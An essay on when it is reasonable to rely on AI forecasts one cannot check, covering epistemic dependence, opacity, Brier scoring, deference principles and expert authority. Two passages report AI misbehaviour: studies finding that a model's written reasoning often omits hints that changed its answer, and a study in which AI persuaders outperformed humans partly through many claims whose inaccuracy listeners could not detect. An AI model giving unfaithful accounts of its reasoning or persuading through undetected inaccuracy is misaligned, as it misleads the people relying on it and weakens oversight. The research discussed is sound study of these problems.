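# Relying on AI forecasts that one cannot check

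## What it is to rely on a forecast one cannot check

A probabilistic forecast states how likely a future event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a bridge will fail within ten years. Most people who act on such forecasts could not reproduce them. They rely on weather services, actuaries, engineers, and now also AI systems that take in large amounts of data and return a probability with a few paragraphs of explanation. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means holding a belief on the basis of someone else's reasons that one does not have or could not assess. Meteorologists and statisticians have developed ways to score forecasters once the outcomes are known. Both the philosophical work and the scoring methods are relevant to deciding when it is reasonable to act on a forecast one cannot check.

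Suppose a city council has to vote on whether to build a reservoir, and an AI system forecasts a 70% chance of water rationing by 2040 without one. The councillors cannot redo the analysis. The river-flow records and demand figures are split between the water company and the firm that sells the system. Even with every file, no councillor could fit a hydrological model or judge whether someone else had fitted one well. They also have only six weeks before the vote, and it may be fourteen years before they can see whether rationing happens.

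Auditing a forecast means checking its data, method and assumptions oneself, which takes access to the data, competence and time. The outcome, by contrast, is not yet available to anyone. A hydrologist with all the files and a free year could audit the forecast, but she would still have to wait to see whether the taps ran dry. The councillors can neither audit the forecast nor wait for the outcome. They can ignore the forecast or defer to it. Deferring means adopting 70% as their own probability because the system gave it.

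### Believing on reasons one does not have

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that deferring to others is often rational, even though it looks like a lapse to anyone taught to think for themselves. Suppose that person A has good evidence for a claim, and person B has none of that evidence but has good reasons to believe that A does. Hardwig held that B's belief in the claim is then rational too, even if B, like the council, has not done the inquiry, is not competent to do it, cannot judge the merits of A's evidence and perhaps cannot understand it.

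Hardwig argued that if a belief were rational only when the believer held the evidence for it, a very large share of the beliefs in any complex society would be irrational. Worse, the more a society found out, the less rational its members would become, since each of them would hold a shrinking fraction of the evidence. He granted that a person can read up on a chosen topic and then decide for herself, but someone who did this for every topic would end up with crude and untested opinions. A councillor who spent a weekend with a spreadsheet and arrived at her own estimate of 40% would have a worse reason to believe it than she has to believe the forecast she cannot check.

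Experts also cannot check most of what they use. Hardwig's example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps another 50, and many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was obtained. If people may not believe something based on evidence that only others have, then nobody knows the results that paper reports.

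Hardwig argued, though, that B's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself, because the case for it gets no stronger when B discovers that A has a case. Many people would object that a report from a reliable source is surely some evidence for what the source reports. Hardwig anticipated this objection and allowed that it depends on what one means by "evidence". He fell back on the weaker claim that B's reasons depend on A's, which is hard to deny. Reasons of this kind are only as good as the reasons they ultimately depend on, and a chain of people deferring to one another has to end with someone who has the evidence.

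Hardwig also listed grounds for refusing to defer. The expert may have an interest in the answer, be lying, be unwilling to admit a mistake, or be giving in to pressure from colleagues. He thought these suspicions matter more when a layperson raises them than when a fellow expert does, because colleagues can test the argument and will catch a biased one, while the layperson has only the expert's word. When experts disagree and ranking them doesn't settle the question, he advised suspending belief or admitting that one's choice has no rational basis.

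He did not explain how B could get good reasons to rely on A. He called the problem of identifying the real experts "excruciating" and left it for later, but it is nearly the whole difficulty for the council. One can ask a second expert about the first, as a patient asks her doctor about cardiologists, but one then needs good reasons to rely on the second expert.

### Why the method is closed

With an AI system, it is also unclear who is at the end of the chain. The answer depends on why the council cannot see how the system reached 70%.

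The council may be unable to check the forecast because the vendor keeps the method secret. That obstacle is commercial or legal, and a contract or court order could remove it. If the vendor has published everything but only a trained hydrologist can follow it, the council can hire one. The problem is harder when no human could work through the computation at all.

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) gives the standard definition of this last case. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that matter to whether the result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if that person's nature makes it impossible to ever know them all. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, most of which run too fast and are too complex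 for any person or group to retrace. With the 99 physicists, someone understood each part of the experiment, even though no single author understood the whole. But a long simulation has steps that nobody has ever looked at. So either the machine counts as the holder of the evidence in Hardwig's sense, or the chain ends in something other than evidence for the claim, such as grounds for thinking the process is usually right.

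The length of a computation may not be the only obstacle to understanding it. Humphreys quoted the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature, so a person could have every step and still not understand the result. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, therefore finds Humphreys' definition of opacity too narrow. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some of the opacity of simulations and machine learning does not come from the observer's limits.

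A blog essay, *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026), points out that human minds too are often opaque to one another in exactly Humphreys' sense, and often to themselves. An experienced engineer who says that a dam looks wrong can't list the workings of her own brain, so if essential opacity ruled out reliance, it would rule out relying on her too.

One can ask the engineer for her reasons, but the reasoning an AI system writes out before it answers may not show how it reached the answer. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026) reviews evidence that it often doesn't. In some experiments, researchers planted a hint in the question that changed the answer, but the written reasoning never mentioned the hint. In others, researchers altered the written steps and the answer frequently stayed the same.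 Levy and colleagues also trained a model to predict, from a single run, how likely a reasoning model was to repeat its answer and which parts of the question had affected that answer. The trained predictor did better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did by reading the same text. The reasoning models studied were small, but the paper also cites work showing that written reasoning does not necessarily become more faithful as models grow. The paragraphs that come with the council's 70% may therefore contain a good argument, which a hydrologist can judge as an argument, but they are weak evidence of how the system got its number.

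### What kind of claim the 70% is

The council's number has an "unless" in it. Climate scientists have firm vocabulary for this, because their results depend so heavily on what people decide to emit. In the glossary of its 2021 assessment, IPCC's *Annex VII*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (the UN body that reviews climate research) separates three things:

- A *prediction*, or forecast in the strict sense, estimates how the climate will actually evolve from a particular starting state.
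- A *projection* describes how it would evolve on assumptions that may or may not come true, for instance about future emissions or technology.
- A *scenario* is a coherent and plausible story about how the future may develop. It makes no claim to be the future that will happen, and it often supplies the assumptions for a projection.

According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, written for users of its climate data, a projection becomes a forecast as soon as someone calls it "most likely".

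The council has a projection, a forecast conditional on the city not building a reservoir. It probably also depends on unstated conditions about population, farming upstream and the price of water. Suppose the 70% is conditional on the city growing as fast as its planning office expects, and that with slower growth the figure would be 30%. If the councillors think the two growth paths equally likely, their probability of rationing without a reservoir should be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%. The system gave the probability for a narrower case than the council had in mind, which isn't a mistake. A councillor can discover this without knowing any hydrology, by asking what conditions the forecast depends on.

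The condition also limits what anyone can learn afterwards. If the council builds the reservoir, nobody will observe whether the city would have rationed water without it, so nobody can check the 70% against an outcome.

### How to score a forecaster

A single probability is hard to fault even once the outcome is known. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rationing can claim success if it happens, and can otherwise point out that the forecast left a 30% chance that it wouldn't. Scoring a forecaster requires many resolved questions, meaning questions whose outcomes are known.

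One property to look for is calibration. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* opens with an example in which a forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, about 30% of the events given a 30% probability happen, and likewise for every other probability. Another property is discrimination, which is how far the forecaster gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

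The most common score, the Brier score, reflects both. The meteorologist Brier proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. For yes-or-no questions, the score now usually runs from 0 to 1, and a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice as large.

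Suppose the council's system forecast water shortages in five towns last summer, and two of them had shortages. The last two columns show the scores of a rival forecaster who gave every town the base rate (the overall frequency of the event), which here is 40%.

| Town | System's forecast | Shortage? | Squared error | Base-rate forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | yes | 0.01 | 40% | 0.36 |
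| B | 60% | yes | 0.16 | 40% | 0.36 |
| C | 60% | no | 0.36 | 40% | 0.16 |
| D | 20% | no | 0.04 | 40% | 0.16 |
| E | 10% | no | 0.01 | 40% | 0.16 |
| **Brier score (mean)** | | | **0.116** | | **0.240** |

The rival is perfectly calibrated, because it forecast 40% five times and two of the five shortages happened. The system is slightly miscalibrated, because its 60% forecasts came true half the time and the towns it put at 10% and 20% had no shortages. Yet the system's score is less than half the rival's.

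The arithmetic behind this is short. A Brier score equals the uncertainty in the events, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination. The uncertainty is the base rate times its complement, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and it is the same for every forecaster facing these towns. For the miscalibration penalty, group the forecasts by the number stated, square the gap between that number and the frequency in its group, and average over the forecasts; the system's comes to 0.016. The discrimination credit averages the squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate, which gives 0.14. So the system gets 0.24 + 0.016 − 0.14 = 0.116, and the rival gets 0.24 + 0 − 0. (Five towns are far too few for a real assessment. A group with one forecast in it always has a frequency of 0% or 100%, which flatters the discrimination figure.)

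A source that always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no information specific to the particular case. If 40% of comparable cities ration water over a given span of years, a system could forecast 40% for each of them and always be right on average. A council that didn't know the base rate would learn it from the forecast, but would learn nothing about its own river.

Miscalibration is also easier to correct for than a lack of information. Brier published a record of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecaster gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained about half the time, and when the chance given was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. The forecaster was badly overconfident but still knew a good deal about rain. Anyone with that record could have read "90%" as "50%" and kept using the forecasts. No such correction would help with a forecaster who gives the same probability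 every day, because those forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

Brier had seen forecasters choose their statements to suit the scoring system instead of the weather, and he wanted a score that gave them no reason to. Under his score, a forecaster who believes the probability is *p* but reports *q* expects a penalty of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. The plain distance from the outcome, without squaring, is not a proper scoring rule. Under it, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and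 0.30 for reporting 100%, and so does better by exaggerating.

Even a good Brier score needs a point of comparison. The forum essay *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* observes that nobody knows the true probability of an event, so nobody can say exactly how hard a question was. A score of 0.05 is excellent for forecasting elections a year away but poor for forecasting whether the sun will rise. The IPCC glossary also warns that no single measure sums up the quality of a forecast.

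Suppose the vendor shows the council an excellent score over several hundred resolved questions. The council would still have to ask four things. The first is whether the system is *able*, meaning whether the score reflects knowledge that carries over from last summer's shortages to rationing in 2040. The second is whether it is *honest*, since a proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only if the forecaster cares about the score, and a vendor with a stake in the reservoir may care more about the vote. The third is whether the forecast *alters the event*, since households that read "70%" in the newspaper may start saving water. The fourth is who *supplies the evidence*, since the same firm may keep the river records and choose which of its past forecasts to show.

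## When a better forecaster's probability should become one's own

Suppose the vendor has shown the council a good record, and the councillors accept that the system forecasts water shortages better than they do. One of them had privately put the chance of rationing at 30%. She might now reason like this:

1. The system is more accurate than I am on questions of this kind.
2. I should adopt the probability of a more accurate source as my own.
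3. The number in the report is the system's probability.
4. So I should adopt the number in the report, which is 70%.

The conclusion follows from the premises. But each premise can be false, and premise 2, which sounds the most innocent, causes the most trouble.

### More accurate on which questions

A track record covers particular questions, so success in forecasting one summer's shortages may not carry over to 2040. The system may be better than the councillor at hydrology overall but worse on this claim, because rationing depends partly on the decisions of the city's politicians, whom she knows.

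It also matters why the system is more accurate. Ned Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguished a database expert, who has more information, from an analyst expert, who is better at working out what information implies. If the system's only advantage is the river-flow records, any competent consultant with the same records would do as well, so the council could buy the data and get a second opinion. But if the system is better at analysis, giving the councillors the records would not make them as accurate.

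A source with a Brier score worse than 0.25 does not deserve anyone's deference, even if it is more accurate than a councillor, because she could do better than both its forecasts and her own by always saying 50%.

Premise 3 fails if the vendor publishes a different number from the one its model computed, but the councillor can often do without this premise. If the track record consists of published reports, it measures how accurate those reports are. She can then defer to a new report even if its number differs from the model's, provided the vendor produced it in the same way as the earlier ones.

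### The deference principle

Philosophers write premise 2 as a rule about conditional probability:

P(A | the expert's probability for A is *x*) = *x*

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), Adam Elga says that one treats a source as an "expert" if, supposing that the source gives a claim A a probability of *x*, one gives A the same probability, for any *x*. His example is a local weather forecaster. If her probability for rain is 60%, his is too. He defers to her judgement and also to her information, since she has all of his and more. He would stop deferring if he could see that she was drunk or if he had relevant information that she lacked.

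The formula constrains the councillor's own 30%, even though that number doesn't appear in it. If she treats the system as an expert, her estimate before she opens the report has to equal the average of the numbers she thinks it might contain, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she expected either 10% or 70%. Then she must have thought 10% twice as likely as 70%, since 2/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 70% = 30%. If she had been sure the report would give 70%, because she knew who was paying for it, and had still put the probability of rationing at 30%, she would not have been treating the system as an expert.

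Elga's forecaster may also lack a fact that he has. In his example, he has been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, gives rain a 5% chance. He shouldn't adopt her 5%, but he shouldn't ignore her either. He should adopt the probability she would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls a source that one treats this way a "guru". If X is the extra information and P′ is the expert's set of probabilities, the rule becomes

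P(A | the expert's probabilities are P′) = P′(A | X)

Suppose the councillor knows that a paper mill that draws a fifth of the city's water will close next year, and the mill hasn't announced it. She should then adopt whatever the system would forecast given the closure. With a human forecaster, she might have to guess that number, and she could easily guess badly, because an analyst expert is better than she is at working out what a fact implies. She can often avoid guessing with an AI system by entering the closure and running the forecast again.

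Adjusting the system's forecast works only for information the system lacks. If someone raises a 70% forecast to 80% because she remembers last summer's drought, and the system already has the rainfall records, she has counted the drought twice.

### A better forecaster whose numbers one should not copy

Premise 2 has a more basic fault. A source can be much more accurate than oneself and still give numbers that one shouldn't copy. Here is an invented record for 100 towns, 35 of which ended up rationing water:

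| System's forecast | Towns | Rationed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| 70% | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 90% | 20 | 19 | 95% |

The system's Brier score is 0.086, far better than the 0.228 it would get by giving every town the base rate of 35%. But anyone who has seen the table should treat a forecast of 70% as 65%.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose in *Deference Done Better* that deferring to a source means preferring to make any decision one might face with the source's probabilities instead of one's own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. One still decides by one's own values and takes only the probabilities from the source.

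They then ask what a person's probabilities must look like for this preference to make sense. Their answer, which they call Total Trust, is that for any quantity, on the supposition that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, one's own estimate is at least *t*. For the probability of an event, this gives

P(A | the expert's probability for A is at least *x*) ≥ *x*

The only change from the earlier principle is that "is" has become "is at least". The invented system satisfies the new principle. Of the 40 towns to which it gave 70% or more, 32 (80%) rationed water. The same rule holds for low forecasts. Of the 80 towns to which it gave 70% or less, 16 (20%) rationed water.

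Suppose a reservoir is worth building when the chance of rationing is above 68%. Towns that know only the base rate won't build. If they instead build whenever the system's forecast is above 68%, 40 towns build. They break even if 27.2 of the 40 would otherwise have rationed, and 32 would have. So the towns do better overall by delegating, even though the 20 that heard "70%" should not, on the full record, have built. The forum post *Local Trust* makes the same point with a forecaster called Alice, who is overconfident when she gives 75%. Someone who must choose whether to delegate before hearing her number should let her decide, but should still not adopt 75% as their own probability if she gives it.

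Dorst and colleagues came to this rule through a different problem, which is that an expert can be unsure whether it is the expert. Suppose "the expert" means whichever of two models is better, and the better one gives only a 70% probability that it is the better one. Once the councillor supposes that this model is the better one, her probability for that is 100% and the model's is still 70%, so she cannot adopt all of its probabilities. A common fix is to adopt the probabilities the expert would give if it had the information that it was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this fix is too weak. In their example there are two possibilities, and whichever is true, the expert puts 80% on the other one. A person who is evenly split between the two can satisfy the revised rule while knowing that every even-money bet favored by the expert's probabilities will lose.

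Total Trust rules that case out. It has to cover quantities as well as events. The paper describes a person who expects to lose 0.26 on a bet that an expert would always accept, even though the person trusts the expert about the probability of every event. The bet pays 29, −3 or −13.

The main theorem is that Total Trust holds exactly when one would hand over every decision to the expert. A further result is that it holds exactly when one expects the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure. So if premise 1 is true in this strong sense, the councillor has good reason to let the system's probabilities guide her vote, but she does not yet have a reason to adopt 70% as her own probability.

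Deference is also usually limited to certain subjects. Dorst and colleagues would defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Similarly, the council can take its probability of rationing from the system and decide for itself how bad rationing would be.

### From 30% to 62%

Both rules assume that the source deserves deference. Elga thinks this assumption is rarely fully justified, partly because nobody should be certain of their own ability to pick good advisers. The natural response is to give the source's probability partial weight.

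Suppose that, having read the report, the councillor is 80% confident that it deserves deference. She puts the other 20% on its being uninformative, meaning that the number has no connection with whether the city will ration water. If the report deserves deference, her probability should be 70%. If it is uninformative, she is back where she started, at 30%. So her probability is

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

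This assumes that she has no relevant information that the system lacks, and that her 30% has some basis. If it has none, she would do better to use the share of comparable cities that have rationed water, when she can find it.

The difference between 62% and 70% may not matter to the vote. If rationing would cost the city twice as much as a reservoir that prevented it, the council should build at any probability above 50%, so it should build at either number but not at her original 30%.

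The 0.8 is her confidence after reading the report, which can change that confidence. Elga would follow his forecaster if she were confident of snow, but he would conclude that she was crazy if she were confident that it would rain eggplants. *Preemptive Authority*, a paper about outrageous expert judgments, uses a similar example, a forecast of falling millstones, and finds that most philosophers share this intuition.

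Less absurd numbers can have a milder version of the same effect. Suppose the report had come back at 97%. The councillor thinks a good system would produce such an extreme figure for a city like hers 5% of the time, and an uninformative one 25% of the time. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in the system falls from 0.8 to

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 4/9

and her probability of rationing becomes 4/9 × 97% + 5/9 × 30%, or about 60%. The more alarming report leaves her slightly less alarmed than the report of 70% did. (Her confidence survived the 70% intact only if she thought good and uninformative systems equally likely to produce that number.)

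Whether she is right to react this way depends on how reliably she can tell when an answer is absurd. Elga discusses two friends who split a modest restaurant bill, where one gets $28 each and the other gets $280. Elga normally thinks that people who are equally good at arithmetic should give each other's answers the same weight as their own. But here the first friend can favour her own answer, because even before doing the sum she would have expected an answer that struck her as insane to be probably wrong. If the other friend finds $28 just as insane, and each has been right about equally often in their past disputes of this sort, the first friend can no longer favour her answer for that reason.

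Most people have checked many restaurant bills, but a councillor has no comparable record of hydrological forecasts that sounded absurd and turned out to be wrong. In *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, Roussos (2020) imagines opening a weather app and finding a 30% chance that a hurricane will hit London on Thursday. A strict Bayesian would combine that report with prior probabilities for the hurricane and for the app giving exactly that number. But most Londoners have never considered either probability, and Roussos questions how much they know about hurricanes anyway. Experts regularly tell laypeople surprising things. If the councillor discounted every forecast that surprised her, she would learn least from the forecasts that were most informative to her.

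She might buy a second forecast instead. Suppose another firm's system gives 40%. Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, shows that she can't consistently defer to either firm when she has only its forecast and take some average when she has both and they differ, unless she is certain that the two forecasts will agree. Suppose 90% is the highest number either firm ever gives. Whenever firm A gives 90%, firm B gives 90% or less, so her average is at most 90%, and it is lower every time they differ. Her probability across all the occasions when firm A gives 90% therefore averages less than 90%, which means she is not deferring to firm A. She can defer fully to the firm she thinks is better, or use both forecasts without deferring fully to either.

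### Whether an expert's word replaces one's own reasons

The councillor's 62% still slightly reflects her own opinion. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) and related papers that it shouldn't. On her account, a source is an authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what it believes than by working the matter out myself. Its belief then replaces my other reasons for and against the claim, which philosophers call preemption. Jennifer Lackey disagrees, and in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) she treats the expert as an adviser whose testimony is evidence to weigh with the rest.

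The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose the system gets yes-or-no questions right 80% of the time, the councillor gets them right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 44% of questions, and the system will be right in 73% of those disagreements. If she can't tell which ones it has got wrong, she can match its accuracy only by never overruling it. Overruling it in a quarter of the disagreements would lower her accuracy from 80% to 75%.

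Lackey replies that one could do better than the expert by deferring except when certain that the expert is wrong. This would work if the councillor could reliably spot the system's mistakes. But then the system would not be the better source on those questions, and she shouldn't have been deferring to it about them.

Raz's argument is less decisive for probabilities than for verdicts, because a person can use her own opinion without overruling the system. In the same example, the system is right 86% of the time when she agrees with it and 73% of the time when she doesn't. If she ignores her opinion and gives the system's answer 80% every time, her expected Brier score is 0.160. If she gives it 86% or 73% according to whether she agrees, her score is 0.156. Letting the system's answer replace her own reasons therefore makes her score 0.004 worse. Even that difference depends on her mistakes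 being independent of the system's. If everything she knows is already in the system's data, her opinion may not improve the forecast.

On accuracy alone, then, the adviser view is right in principle, but the difference is small. The disagreement matters more when the expert is dishonest. Lackey (2021), in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, objects that preemption leaves people open to abuse. According to Forrai's *Episztemikus tekintély*, her example is doctors who touched women patients improperly. A patient may have a strong sense that something is wrong, but if the doctor's word replaces her own reasons, she has to set that sense aside.

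Defenders of preemption had already faced a similar objection about a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. Zagzebski and Elga both answered that the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority. She might be 99% sure that he knows more about medicine than she does, but she is even surer that nobody should take 4,000 pills. Under the rule, she should defer if she judges him superior on this question, so she can comply by withdrawing that judgement. Lackey doubts that she can do this, because if the doctor's word has displaced her own reasons, it is unclear how she could recognise the advice as outrageous. The usual response is that she sets her reasons aside only when deciding how many pills to take, and may still use them to decide whether he deserves to be her authority.

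Hexsel also defends a restricted version of preemption, which allows a person to rationally disagree with an authority in limited cases. Hexsel argues that accepting this version does not leave people defenseless against predators.

These replies work well in the case of the 4,000 pills, but they help less against a competent predator, who will keep his claims plausible. A medically pointless examination can sound necessary, and a forecast that a vendor has raised from 55% to 70% looks the same as an honest forecast of 70%. The content of such a claim gives the listener no reason to withdraw her trust, so she needs evidence about the source. The council, for example, needs to know who gets paid if the city builds.

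A council also has to justify its reliance to other people. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, distinguishes a strong and a weak form of deference in English law on expert evidence, and argues that only the weak form is appropriate in court or in any other setting where people can publicly justify their reliance on experts. A private citizen may believe a forecast because she has always found the source dependable, but a councillor who votes to spend public money should be able to tell a resident why it is dependable.

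### Trusting a system or relying on it

Trusting a friend differs from relying on a clock because it involves expecting the friend to act responsibly, so a friend's lie is a betrayal while a stopped clock is only a disappointment. Many philosophers think that science depends on this kind of trust. Hardwig's 99 physicists could use one another's results because each was accountable for a part of the experiment that the others didn't understand.

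Inkeri Koskinen argues that AI breaks this arrangement, and that there is not yet a satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science, meaning a good account of how scientists who use AI can depend on one another for knowledge. If a deep neural network is essentially opaque, nobody understands everything it learned in training, so other scientists have no one they could trust to understand it. The network can't take that person's place, because it can't take responsibility.

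Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies with the case of AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists use its predictions even though its workings are opaque. Ortmann argues that reliance on an opaque system requires reliability, not trust. Compelling empirical tests, properly carried out by trustworthy researchers, must have established that the network is reliable in the relevant context.

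This seems right about AlphaFold2. In 2020, the organisers of a prediction competition gave entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had determined but not yet published, and then compared the predictions with the measurements. No one had to understand the network to see how well it had done. In Ortmann's argument, we trust the people who tested the system rather than the people who understand it. The testers have evidence about how reliable the system is, but they don't have the system's evidence about proteins.

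The council's case is harder on both counts. Laboratories can determine another protein's shape and compare it with the prediction within months, but nobody can check forecasts for 2040 yet. Tests on last summer's shortages show only that the forecasts were reliable in a different context. And if the vendor ran the tests, the council has to trust the vendor, which it had hoped to avoid.

The general theory behind this kind of answer is reliabilism, according to which a belief is justified if a process that usually gets things right produced it, whether or not the believer can see how the process works. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied it to computer simulations in 2018 under the name computational reliabilism. They accept that simulations can be essentially opaque and look for grounds for reliance outside the steps of the computation:

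- *Verification and validation.* Does the program correctly solve the equations it is meant to solve, and do its results match observations, such as past river flows?
- *Robustness.* Do different models, or the same model under different assumptions, give similar results?
- *History.* How have this method and its relatives succeeded and failed before?
- *Expert knowledge.* What do people who know the subject make of the model and its results?

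A hydrologist could look into all four grounds for the council without retracing the computation behind the 70%. But some of the grounds may hold while others fail. For example, a model can reproduce forty years of river flows and still go wrong when the climate moves outside the range of those years.

A well-known difficulty for reliabilism, which Elga illustrates with colour vision, applies here too. If having reliable eyes were enough for someone to know that a wall was red, she could look at many walls, note each time that her eyes had got the colour right, and conclude that they were reliable. But she would only have compared her eyes with themselves. The council would make the same mistake if it ran the system ten times, got about 70% each time, and took the agreement as proof of accuracy. Checking the forecast against a second product built on the same model would be little better.

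An AI system can be an *authority* if an authority is just a source that one judges more accurate than oneself. Zagzebski's stricter definition requires the authority to form its beliefs in a way that one would conscientiously judge worth imitating. A councillor can judge whether a hydrologist works carefully, but she can judge little about an opaque system except its results. On Zagzebski's account, it is therefore doubtful that the system's forecast could replace the councillor's own reasons, even if its record were excellent.

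### What deference costs in understanding

In the arithmetic so far, accuracy is the only goal. Christoph Jäger rejects preemption partly because he thinks understanding is also a main aim of inquiry. Michel Croce argues that a good authority should be sensitive to what the less informed person needs and help that person think. A source that gives only numbers, however accurate, provides neither understanding nor this kind of help.

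The loss is practical as well. A councillor who has adopted the system's 62% probability of rationing can weigh it against the cost of a reservoir, but she can't tell from it whether fixing leaking pipes would do as much good, or whether the probability would fall sharply if one large farm upstream changed its crops. A hydrologist who understood why rationing was likely could answer such questions and might think of an option nobody had put to the council. Asking the system for a forecast for each alternative is a good idea, but the councillor would be deferring to those forecasts too, and she would still have to know which alternatives to ask about.

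She could also ask the system to explain its forecast. If the explanation is sound, she may learn some hydrology from it. But learning enough to judge whether it is sound takes time, and saving time was one reason to defer.

Widespread deference also does harm that no single council would notice. Elga mentions the temptation to adopt the pooled opinion of one's peers instead of thinking an issue through. This creates a free-rider problem, because the pool is informative only while enough people think for themselves. Suppose ten cities each employ an engineer who forecasts independently. If nine of the ten agree, a council learns a good deal, but if all ten copy the same system, their agreement adds no evidence for its forecast. Copying may still be rational for each engineer, since the system is more accurate than she is, but the cities lose the separate estimates that might have exposed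 its mistakes.

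## Signs of reliability that a non-expert can read, and how people use them

The councillor who ended up at 62% was 80% confident that the report deserved deference. She needs a way to reach that 80% without knowing any hydrology, a problem Hardwig left for later. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, addressed it by imagining a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject that she would rely on, so she can't check the experts' answers against her own. She also can't become an expert before she has to decide.

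Goldman compares her to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was really there and how good each one's eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might do the same job for experts:

- the arguments they give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people qualified to judge them, including the appraisals behind degrees and licences
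- their interests and biases
- their past record

Goldman thinks the past record may be the best of the five signs, and the next section covers the records of AI forecasters. But a record of forecasting last summer's shortages is little evidence of how accurate a forecast for 2040 will be, so the council has to rely on the other four signs more than it would like. Goldman was writing about human experts, and all four work differently when the source is an AI system.

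A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, rejects his way of posing the problem. It agrees that a novice has very little hope of settling the disputed question herself, but argues against trying to solve the problem by assessing the experts instead.

### Arguments that a novice can only half follow

Goldman separates the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric ones, which only experts can assess, and exoteric ones, which a layperson can check. A councillor can look up the claim in the council's report that the city's population has grown by a fifth since 2010, but she can't assess the claim that evaporation from the upper catchment will rise faster than rainfall. Most of the premises that matter will be esoteric, and she is also badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion.

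She might still learn something from the way the experts argue. Suppose one expert answers every point the other makes, while the other leaves several points unanswered. The novice can't tell whether the answers are correct, but Goldman thinks she may reasonably take this as a sign that the first expert knows more. He calls this indirect justification, because she is reasoning about the experts and not about rivers. He gives much less weight to quick and smooth replies, since practised debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too.

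This reasoning depends on ignorant people finding it hard to answer objections, but a language model can write a fluent answer to almost any objection, on either side of a question, in a few seconds.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive such answers are. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system that argued for the position, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

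| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | none | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | practised against the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
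| AI systems | | about 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions, and most of the human persuaders were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, an AI system and professional fundraisers each tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

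The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making false claims. The correlation between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and their feeling that the partner had "lied or made things up" was 0.05.

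This is a problem for indirect justification. A novice who counts the points that each side has answered will favour whichever side writes more. The researchers had also assigned each AI its position, so an AI's success was no evidence that its position was right.

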